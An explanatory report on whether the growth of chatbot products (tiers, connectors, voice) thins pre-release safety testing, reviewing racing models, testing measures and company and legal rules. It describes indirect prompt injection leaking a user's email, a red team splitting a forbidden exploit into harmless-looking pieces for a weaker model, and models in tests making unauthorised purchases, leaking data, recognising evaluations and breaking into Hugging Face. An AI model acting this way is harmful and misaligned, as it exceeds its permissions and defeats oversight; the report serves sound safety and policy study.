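# How the commercial expansion of AI chatbots affects safety testing before release

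## What a chatbot product adds to a model, and how safety is tested

An AI chatbot is a commercial product built around a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to carry on a conversation. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Before releasing a new model, companies run safety evaluations, which test whether the system can cause harm, whether people can misuse it and whether it misbehaves unprompted. They report the results in a document called a system card, or sometimes a model card.

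ChatGPT began in November 2022 as a free, text-only chatbot. It now has several price levels, editions for companies, links to other software, and voice, images and video, and its competitors have grown the same way. All of this needs testing, but it is hard to find out whether testing has kept up, because companies may not publish their results or may publish results that nobody outside can check. A more basic problem is that many tests cover the model rather than the product people use.

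### One question, followed through the product

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from a user's question to a chatbot's answer into nine layers, only one of which is the model. For example, the user might have a paid account, photograph two bottles of cleaner and ask whether they are safe to mix.

The chat window takes in the text and the photograph. The product looks up the user's account and chooses a model based on the subscription, any experimental features and the company's routing rules. Routing might send an easy question to a fast, cheap model and a hard one to a model that reasons for longer. Next the product gathers the user's saved instructions, the conversation so far and perhaps memories of earlier ones. The company adds a system prompt, which is a block of hidden instructions on how the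 model should behave, and a setting for how much reasoning it may do. The model starts producing text only after these steps. It may stop to use a tool, such as a web search for the ingredients of the two cleaners. The answer then goes through formatting, and possibly more filters, before it reaches the screen.

Filters can block a request or change which model answers it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a general-access model released in September 2026, describes a two-stage filter against cyberattacks. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything related to hacking to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block it. In most Claude apps, Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, has flagged cybersecurity questions sent to the older Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions sent to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's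 product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. A person who selects Fable 5.2 and asks about a virus may therefore get an answer from Opus 5.

Developers reach the model through an API, a programming interface that leaves out the system prompt, memory and automatic tools unless the developer adds them. API customers also have to set up the Opus fallback themselves. Testers often use the API too, and Wang and colleagues found that a model can score differently there than in the chat window on the same questions.

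*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) divides a chatbot product into a model layer, a system layer of hidden instructions, filters, tools, routing and computing budgets, and a surface layer, where the chatbot and the API can differ. A company can change the system layer without renaming the model. None of the nine providers examined in the paper published enough for an outsider to confirm that customers get the version described in the safety report.

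### Tiers, enterprise editions, integrations and multimodal features

A subscription tier is a price level that determines which models, features and amounts of computing a user gets. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 on its Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans. Some expensive tiers include parallel sampling, in which the product runs a model several times on one question and chooses or combines the answers. Grok 4 Heavy, which xAI began selling in July 2025 at $300 a month, works roughly this way. If a model solves a task with probability *p* in a single run, at least one of *n* independent runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 57% for *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 8. The subscriber benefits only if the product can identify the good answer, and real runs tend to make the same mistakes, so the true gain is usually smaller. Still, a test of single runs can understate what the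 top tier can do.

An enterprise edition is a version for organisations, with its own terms for data, administration and customisation. Those terms can affect safety measures. By default, Anthropic keeps Fable conversations for 30 days to monitor them for misuse, but it has promised some customers that it won't keep their data. For them it is preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which run the automated monitoring on data in the customer's own systems. Eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with no retention until the safeguards are ready, and will then adopt the new monitoring. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) had already described enterprise safeguards as part of the Fable 5.1 launch, and suggested that future releases may all need both a smarter model and tools that address customers' concerns.

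Integrations link the chatbot to email, a browser, a file store or another company's app. ChatGPT's current plugins let the model act inside a connected service. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's new top model that September, includes safety results for chats with plugins connected. Integrations also create the main opening for prompt injection, in which a chatbot wrongly obeys instructions hidden in a web page, email or file it reads. If the search about the cleaners turned up a page with an invisible instruction to forward the user's latest emails to a stranger, a chatbot with access to the mailbox might do it. OpenAI calls this "indirect" prompt injection, and uses "direct" for a user's attempt to override the company's own instructions.

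The photograph of the bottles involves a multimodal feature, the ability to take in or produce speech, images or video as well as text. OpenAI tested Astra with a set of forbidden requests that combine pictures with words, because a sentence that looks harmless alone can mean something else next to an image.

### How the products grew

OpenAI added all four to ChatGPT between February and September 2023, starting with the Plus subscription, followed by plugins, an enterprise edition, and finally voice and image input. The other companies took longer and added them in a different order.

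| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini (Bard until 2024) | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid tier | February 2023 | September 2023 | February 2024 | Paid from its start in late 2023 |
| Business edition | August 2023 | May 2024 | February 2024 | December 2025 |
| Links to other software | March 2023 | September 2024 | September 2023 | Posts on X, from the start |
| Image input | September 2023 | March 2024 | July 2023 | October 2024 |
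| Voice conversation | September 2023 | May 2025 | August 2024 | February 2025 |

OpenAI then added a more expensive ChatGPT subscription and connected ChatGPT to other software. In December 2024 it launched the $200-a-month Pro tier and, within days, added live video to voice conversations. In February 2025 Pro subscribers got deep research, a tool that browses for many minutes and writes a report. OpenAI added connectors to workplace files in June, automatic routing between models in August, and third-party apps and a browser in October. By 2026 more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to press coverage cited by Wang and colleagues.

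Companies now add features to their chatbot products without waiting for a new model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. On September 29, it added an appendix to the Astra system card for "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model.

### The tests before release

Dangerous-capability tests measure how much a model could help someone cause harm, mainly through biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, and how far it could automate AI research. The company sets thresholds in advance and judges whether the model has crossed them. Anthropic concluded that its 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare expertise needed to make a novel one. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, its highest level, for cyberattack capability.

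The way a company counts refusals can affect a model's test score as much as what the model knows. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge, and the benchmark is an expert score of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%, and OpenAI used this more cautious reading. Companies can also test a version that refuses less. Anthropic ran its cyber capability tests through the API on Mythos 5.1, which is the same network as Fable 5.1, with all safeguards off. Companies also keep a "helpful-only" version, without any safeguards, for this kind of work.

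Refusal tests check that the model declines harmful requests or answers them safely, and they usually include harmless requests that it should answer. OpenAI draws its hardest cases from real conversations that earlier models handled badly. Jailbreak tests use prompts designed to get the model to comply with harmful requests. In one of OpenAI's versions, an automated attacker adapts over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands all *n* attempts. OpenAI ran both kinds of test without the filters that protect the live product, but it tested the rules for users under 18 with those protections in place. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 and then repeated the harmful requests on claude.ai, its consumer chatbot, where the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the answers.

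In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the system do harm, without being limited to a fixed list of prompts. The contractor Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on, and sent more than 6,500 requests to try to reproduce known software exploits. Anthropic reports that the team never got a complete working exploit from Fable alone. The team did find that it could break a forbidden task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. In four sessions it reached a working exploit by giving such pieces to a second, weaker model or by having that model supply what was missing. Anthropic expects weaker models to manage about as much without Fable's help, which may be right, but a standard refusal test would not have revealed the method.

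The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 prompt injection attacks on a version of Astra with safeguards on. Attackers are more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. OpenAI puts the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds at 8.5%, down from 27% for its previous model.

Alignment tests check whether a model misbehaves when nobody has asked it for anything harmful, for example by ignoring a restriction or lying about having finished a task. OpenAI placed its models in simulated offices with email, sales and project software, and counted unauthorised purchases, leaked data and similar outcomes. It ran the test with and without the confirmation policy, an instruction included by default in the product that tells the model when to stop and ask for approval. The policy cut the rate of bad outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Much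 of Sol's good behaviour in that test therefore came from the product, while very little of Astra's did, and OpenAI had to test both setups to learn this.

One weakness of alignment tests is that models increasingly recognise them as tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic's tools linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little idea of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

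Companies have good reason to rely on the bare model for capability and refusal tests. Filters are meant to reduce what someone misusing the product can get, so the bare model comes close to the worst case. This reasoning is weaker for harms that the product itself introduces, such as leaking email from a connected mailbox or using stored memory to bring up something the user confided weeks earlier at the wrong moment. Testing for these harms requires the product, or at least a version with the same tools and instructions.

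Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house and gave outside testers versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. One of these testers was METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. Its findings on the November model appear in the system card that the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The UK's AI Security Institute examined whether Astra could evade monitoring. The institute finished four tests without tools but could not complete those in which the model acts as an agent, and it noted that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

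The company decides whether to release a model. Anthropic considers outside findings along with its own risk judgements. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also mentions an earlier check, an alignment evaluation that can block OpenAI's own staff from using a model. A company can also limit who gets a model or release it in stages. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one model in two forms, Fable for everyone and the less restricted Mythos for organisations that apply. In a staged release, a small group gets a feature first. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got Astra at launch, and that ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users were due to get it within days. OpenAI had said beforehand that its most advanced cybersecurity abilities would go to a group of testers first.

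### Speed, scope and depth

"More testing" can mean several things, so it helps to fix measures that somebody could check.

Speed here means how long testing lasts. The simplest measure is the testing window, the number of days between when testers get access to a version and when it is released. The British institute mentioned limited time but gave no number of days, so its remark cannot be compared with other testing windows. The version tested also matters, because companies save snapshots of a model throughout training, and ten days with an early snapshot are less useful than ten days with the final one.

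Scope is how many versions and risks the tests cover. A company that sells one model on five plans, with or without web search and with or without image input, sells twenty versions. If it tests two, it has covered 10%. For the other eighteen it relies on proxy results, which are results for one version used as evidence about another. This is often reasonable, since two plans that differ only in their message limits hardly need separate tests, but much less so when the untested version has tools or extra computing that the tested one lacked. Anthropic's system card states which configuration the company evaluated in each section, information outsiders need to count the versions tested.

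Depth is how hard the tests try to find failures. It depends partly on hours and attempts, such as the 74 hours at Trajectory Labs. The rest depends on access, meaning whether testers can give the model tools, fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples, which can remove refusals), use a version without safeguards, and read its reasoning. According to OpenAI, the British institute found up to 80% of Astra's reasoning summaries missing on long simulated cyberattacks. More testing time would not have removed this limit on depth.

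The three can move in opposite directions. The work at Trajectory Labs was deep, but it covered one risk in one configuration. If a company doubles its red-teaming hours but triples the number of versions it sells, the hours per version fall by a third.

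## Why more products could mean less testing of each, or more

A company that triples the number of versions it sells could also triple its testing. Whether it does depends largely on how much a late release or a failed product would cost. Researchers modeled this choice years before ChatGPT was released.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is given a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

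Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, so a team gains little by skimping on safety if µ is large.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But it also adds a disaster risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, at *s* = µ/(*en*). The result is:

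Risk of disaster = 1 − µ/(*en*) if µ < *en*, and 0 otherwise.

With µ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity cuts the risk to zero for two teams and to 60% for five.

Surprisingly, the risk is higher when teams know their own capability or everyone's. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. If everyone's capability is public, the leader skimps on safety whenever the runner-up is close. With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, either kind of knowledge raises the risk from 50% to about 67%. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

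Several of these assumptions fit chatbot markets badly. The *n* in the formula counts rival companies, so the formula doesn't show how adding a fourth subscription tier affects testing. The race in the model ends, while chatbot companies keep releasing new versions. The model also assumes that precautions only slow a team down, but a chatbot that leaks customers' email loses sales. Finally, the model leaves out governments. Fortune (2026) reported that US export controls suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6.

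A narrower claim does apply to chatbots, which is that a company has more to lose from each day of testing when a rival is close. Chatbot companies probably resemble the teams with public information, since launches and benchmark scores show everyone how close the runner-up is. Steven Adler joined OpenAI in December 2020 to manage its product safety processes. In The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a 2025 podcast interview, he recalled that when another developer allowed a use without some guardrail, this was "a meaningful consideration" in whether OpenAI would allow it too. OpenAI's written policy also lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

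### When rivals have reason to cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat the problem as a game between two companies. A company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety, and defects if it doesn't. It can cooperate on safety and still compete on everything else. Let *p* be the probability it gives to its rival cooperating. Its payoff is *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect. Cooperating is rational when

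*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Five conditions therefore make cooperation more likely: trust in the rival (a high *p*), a large shared gain from cooperating (*a*), a small loss from being the only careful company (*b*), a small gain from being the only careless one (*c*), and a bad outcome for everyone if nobody is careful (*d*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies earn 6 each if both test fully and 2 each if both skimp on testing. If only one skimps, it earns 8 and the careful company earns 0. Each company then earns more by skimping, whatever its rival does. Now suppose that business customers leave a careless supplier when a careful one is available, so that a company that skimps alone earns 5 instead of 8. A company can now expect to earn more by testing fully if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Each company still has to trust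 the other to test, because customers have no better supplier to switch to if both skimp.

Askell and colleagues note that one-off games like this make the outlook seem too gloomy, because real companies meet repeatedly and can reward or punish each other. Some companies are now asking for ways to cooperate. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June 2026. OpenAI wants shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* had already proposed that all frontier developers pause certain work when tests find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But these proposals concern the most capable models, so a company could follow them all and still add a poorly tested email connector to its chatbot.

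### Counting versions

Versions can multiply quickly within one company. For example, a hypothetical chatbot with 4 subscription tiers, 3 editions, 3 modalities (text, images and voice) and 5 tools would have 4 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 180 versions if customers used exactly one tool at a time. If they could switch on any combination of tools, including none, there would be 2⁵ = 32 tool settings and 4 × 3 × 3 × 32 = 1,152 versions.

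At 20 staff-days per version, full testing takes 3,600 staff-days in the first case and 23,040 in the second. That is roughly 16 and 105 years of work for one person. To finish within 20 working days, the company would need 180 or 1,152 testers. A sixth tool adds 36 versions in the first case and doubles the number of versions in the second, and the next model requires all the testing again. The company must also pay for computing, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that computing costs are soaring for the researchers who evaluate frontier models.

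Many of the versions hardly differ, so testing every one would be wasteful. The company could instead test one ordinary version, then others that each differ from it in one way. With 3 other tiers, 2 other editions, 2 other modalities and 4 other tools, that makes 12 versions and 240 staff-days, a fifteenth of the time needed to test all 180. The company would then judge the remaining 168 versions by the results from those 12.

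This works only if the features don't interact, and some do. A chatbot with only a browser can read a malicious web page but has no private files to leak, and one with only a file store may have no way to send files out. If a chatbot has both, a prompt injection on the page could make it fetch a file and send it to the attacker. Testing all ten pairs of tools on the ordinary version would add 200 staff-days and could catch this, but it would miss failures that need three tools or that appear only when the user is speaking.

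### Why more products could bring more testing

Drug companies also gain from getting to market quickly, but they don't generally keep lowering their safety standards to compete with each other. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and market forces make these companies bear more of the cost of their failures.

A company's liability could grow as it adds products, because each new feature brings new ways to harm customers, who can sue. US congressman Liccardo wants to use liability to encourage safer models. His bill would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, define the best safety practices, and developers of safer models could escape some liability. Liability is a weaker incentive when the harm falls on people who never bought the product, or is too large for any company or insurer to cover.

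Business customers can ask for test results and refuse to sign without them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that recruits, and sometimes customers and the media, push companies to match a competitor's good practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Amodei runs Anthropic, which benefits from the idea, but he also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". Adler, who is more sceptical, accepts in *Don't rely on a race to the top* that upset customers get faults fixed, but points out that Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. Customers also notice some failures more than others. A company will complain if a chatbot leaks its files, but it is unlikely to find out that the same chatbot helped a stranger with a pathogen.

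A larger product line also brings in money that can pay for testers. The 240 staff-days in the example cost the same whether the chatbot has ten thousand subscribers or ten million, so a successful company can afford much more testing per version than a small one, though it may not spend the money that way.

The shared base model also reduces the work of testing. Adler recalls that developers had to add OpenAI's content filter themselves until OpenAI built more of the safety behaviour into its models. Such an improvement can reach every version at once. If 15 of the 20 staff-days of testing per version go to the base model, the company needs to do that part only once, and the total for all 180 versions falls from 3,600 staff-days to 915. A flaw in the base model spreads just as widely, which is a reason to test that model especially hard.

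Finally, some failures are too rare or too odd to show up in a laboratory. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation out of 100,000. A company that runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it at all. If it releases the feature to 100,000 people who have ten conversations each, it should expect about ten cases. AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) argues more broadly that early release shows what a model can really do, lets more people defend against misuse and gives society time to adapt. It adds that a release to a few selected partners misses most of these benefits.

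This argument works for faults that a company can notice and fix after a few people have run into them, but not for irreversible harm. It also depends on somebody reading the reports. Adler, who also sees value in learning from use, says that releasing a system that falls below a certain standard may be irresponsible, however much the company would learn.

### A minimum testing period

In April 2025 Adler proposed a "minimum testing period" for frontier AI. In the game above, a binding rule would remove the option of being the only company to skimp on testing time, so a careful company could take that time without losing ground to a faster rival. The New York legislator Bores makes a similar case for legal minimum standards in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*. Adler calls his own idea "far from a panacea", and says a minimum could also cover staff, computing power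 and the threats that companies test for. He mentions liability for unreasonable behaviour as an alternative to a fixed number of days.

One existing yardstick is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that Claude compiled and a person spot-checked, quotes this passage.

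Waiting to release a model doesn't stop the company from using it internally. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing before release is probably necessary but not enough, because thieves may steal a model, employees may misuse it, or it may misbehave while the company is using it. Testing can also go wrong, and Axios reported that OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test in July 2026. The AI Futures Project post warns that delaying release also widens the gap between the models companies have and the ones the public knows about. It recommends delaying release only if development and internal use slow down too.

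Adler shares the worry about internal use and would require meaningful testing before a company uses the model for anything except tests. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a version of this. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and then wait a fixed number of days before using that snapshot internally. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, and the auditor could allow early use in an emergency.

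The wait might slow progress less than it seems. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, modelled Amodei's proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, because research would continue with the previous model. They meant this as a criticism, since Amodei hoped to gain a year or two, but the short delay is reassuring for anyone who mainly wants time to test.

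A review's length is also a poor measure of what reviewers do in that time. In June 2026, the US set up a voluntary 30-day review with no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The columnist Potarazu argued that without expertise and sound methods, such a review could be little more than symbolic. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* reported that CAISI's staff had been under a stop-work order for much of the period after Anthropic revealed Mythos.

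The hardest problem for chatbot products is deciding when a new wait should start. In annawang's scheme, a wait applies only to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete it, and the hash identifies only the weights. A new email connector changes neither the model's capability nor its weights, so it wouldn't trigger a wait. If every added feature did, companies would again face something like the 180 versions, and even urgent fixes might be delayed. A workable rule would probably need a shorter test for new features, with more time for those that can read private data or act on the user's behalf.

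### Four predictions

If commercial growth is thinning out safety testing, four things should be visible.

If more products mean less testing of each, the time allowed for testing before each release should shrink. The fairest comparison is between the amounts of time the same company gives the same outside tester over several releases. Automation also speeds up testing, so a shorter testing period is stronger evidence of less testing when testers report that they had to leave work unfinished.

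Companies should rely more on proxy results, even for versions with more tools or computing power than the ones they tested.

If more products mean less testing of each, safety reports are likely to come later. Anthropic has proposed a rule that companies publish a system card when they deploy a new model or add a substantial new capability to an existing one. By that standard, the first report to cover a feature is late by the number of days it follows the launch.

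If companies test added features less carefully than before, failures should be concentrated in those features, such as connectors and voice. This pattern is harder to interpret, because researchers tend to look for faults in whatever is new. A well-tested base model would also produce it, even if companies tested the additions as carefully as before. The strongest evidence is failures that an ordinary test of the finished product would have caught before launch.

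## When a changed product must be tested again: company policies and law

Most written rules on safety testing apply when a company releases a new model, or changes an existing one so much that it could contribute to a catastrophe. A new chatbot feature falls under these rules only if it could have that effect, and the company usually decides whether it could. Testing and publishing a report are separate duties, and a change can trigger one without the other.

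### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that accelerates AI research. The policy requires OpenAI to test "any new or updated deployment" that has a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that no existing safeguards report addresses.

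Under OpenAI's framework, a "deployment" can include a significant change in how the company offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding "significant new features". But the change requires new testing only if it makes the earlier reports on capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". A feature that millions of people use every day may therefore need no new test if it doesn't help anyone obtain a weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

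The framework is more lenient with smaller or fine-tuned versions of weaker models. If the original model is rated below High, the lower of the two danger levels, these versions ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that Adler criticised the company for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models. The exemption now matters less for OpenAI's best models, because it doesn't cover versions of a model rated High or Critical, and Astra is rated Critical.

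A company can also avoid publishing a safety report by deciding that a model isn't at the frontier. OpenAI gave this reason when it released GPT-4.1 without a report in April 2025. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties. It sets a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. For models that fall under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to update its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its basis for accepting the risks. Examples include further training that materially changes what the model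 can do, a serious incident, and "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems" that may materially increase risk. Adding a connector could therefore trigger an update to the report even if the model stays the same.

OpenAI also says it "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe the risks have materially changed, but this wording does not require it to.

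### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. The company can skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its governance body accepts the remaining risk.

Google DeepMind does another full assessment of a later version of the same model only if the version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and the company believes that the increase could materially undermine its justification for accepting the risks. To decide whether a new assessment is needed, the company checks versions of the model after each round of post-training, the stage that turns a raw network into a usable assistant. It looks at things like the model's size, its modality and its scores on general benchmarks.

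The routine check works well for catching a model that has improved through training, but adding an email connector involves no training, so it wouldn't trigger the check. The framework partly makes up for this in the original assessment, where the company tries to use suitable tools and computing power to judge the systems people are likely to build with the model. If the company anticipates a feature well enough, a later test may add little.

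Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on a regular schedule. Version 3.0, announced in February (Anthropic, 2026), introduced Risk Reports, which the company is to publish every three to six months. Each report describes the safety of the company's models at the time of publication, including how their capabilities, the threats and the safeguards relate to one another. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must also discuss how that model changes the analysis.

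A feature launched the day after a Risk Report could therefore wait months to be covered by the next one. But a regular report can assess many small additions together, even if none would have triggered a test alone. Anthropic also recommends that the industry provide a strong argument that people won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm through "product surfaces", such as a chatbot. This standard covers the whole product, not just the model, but it doesn't specify which features need a new test.

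According to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report since April 2026. The reviewers can question whether the company left an important feature out of the report, but their review may come well after the launch.

### California, the EU and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't prescribe particular tests or a minimum testing period.

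SB 53 does not define "substantially modified." Each large developer must explain in its own published framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to report. Google DeepMind does this with its two-part test. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as its SB 53 document, but the conditions there for updating a report apply to models under the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI offers no separate test for California.

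The fines give companies a reason to keep their promises vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to test "as appropriate" takes much less legal risk than one that promises to test every connector for ten days, a promise it can clearly break. The fine is also small for a company of this size, since about 280 subscribers to a $300-a-month plan pay $1 million in a year.

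Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission could begin enforcing them in August 2026 under the Act's timetable. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and must update it if that explanation no longer holds. According to the Code, a model can become more capable or more dangerous through extra tools or computing power, as well as through training. A company that makes such a change deliberately should finish the new assessment before customers get the change.

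Of these rules, the Code comes closest to covering the product. But companies send their Model Reports to a regulator, and the public may see only a summary or nothing. A company could therefore meet its duty to test and report without giving outside researchers anything to check.

The Code also requires companies to reassess their most capable models every six months. OpenAI says it needn't update a model's report if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code, or if a more capable model is due in less than a month. The last exception avoids work on a model that will soon be superseded. However, the older model may stay on sale for much longer than a month, and the new model's report may not cover features that customers still use with the older one.

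New York's RAISE Act, which Bores promoted, became law in December 2025. Amendments agreed with the governor made it similar to SB 53, including in its focus on new and substantially modified models. It is due to take effect in January 2027, so it imposed no reporting duties on the launches of 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that company frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. This helps explain why the laws share the companies' focus on models and catastrophic risks.

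### One model with three new features

Suppose a company has tested a frontier model and released it in a text chatbot. It then adds only an expensive tier with parallel sampling, a connector that reads and sends email, and a voice mode. How the rules apply depends partly on how the company built these features, and the table gives the most natural reading of each policy or law.

| Rule | Parallel sampling | Email connector | Voice mode |
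|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | New test if it could cross a threshold and the old reports no longer apply | Same condition; ordinary email leaks fall outside it | Same condition; persuasion falls outside it |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Possible light test; report update if the case for accepting the risk fails | Report update if the integration materially increases severe risk | Report update if the new use materially increases severe risk |
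| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Next Risk Report; unclear whether a stronger setting counts as a more capable model | Next Risk Report | Next Risk Report |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Unclear: performance rises, but the model is the same version | Probably nothing | Check if the company trained the model for speech; otherwise probably nothing |
| SB 53 | Unclear: depends on the company's definition | Probably nothing | New report if the training was a substantial modification |
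| EU Code | Report update if the extra computing undermines the case for accepting the risk | Same condition, for the extra tool | Same condition, for the new use or capability |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California |

Parallel sampling is the hardest problem for rules written around models. In the earlier example, eight runs raised the chance of at least one success from 10% to 57%. If the company had set its warning level at 40%, one run would fall well below it and eight could exceed it, even though the model's weights are the same.

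Under OpenAI's framework, the original tests should already have covered a new tier that uses parallel sampling. Evaluators are supposed to use the highest-capability system settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that rarely refuses. If those tests included parallel sampling, the company can launch the tier without repeating them. Otherwise, the old result is weak evidence about the new tier. OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what people may later get out of a model, because techniques keep improving.

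The email connector's most likely failure is a prompt injection that leaks a customer's messages. This would be serious for the customer but would fall far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Even the frontier rules that mention integrations or tools would probably not require a test for it, though they might if the connector let an attack spread between mailboxes on a large scale. Privacy and consumer law can apply to smaller leaks, and companies may test for them even when the frontier rules don't require it.

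It is also hard to know in advance which connectors will materially increase risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly when a system's capabilities depend on its tools and surrounding software. If a rule requires retesting only when risk materially increases, a company may therefore have to test a connector to find out whether the rule applies.

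For voice, it matters how the company built the feature. If it trained the model itself to understand and produce speech, that creates a new version, which Google DeepMind's check would cover. If it used separate programs to turn speech into text and text into speech, the model hasn't changed. The two products could seem almost identical to the user.

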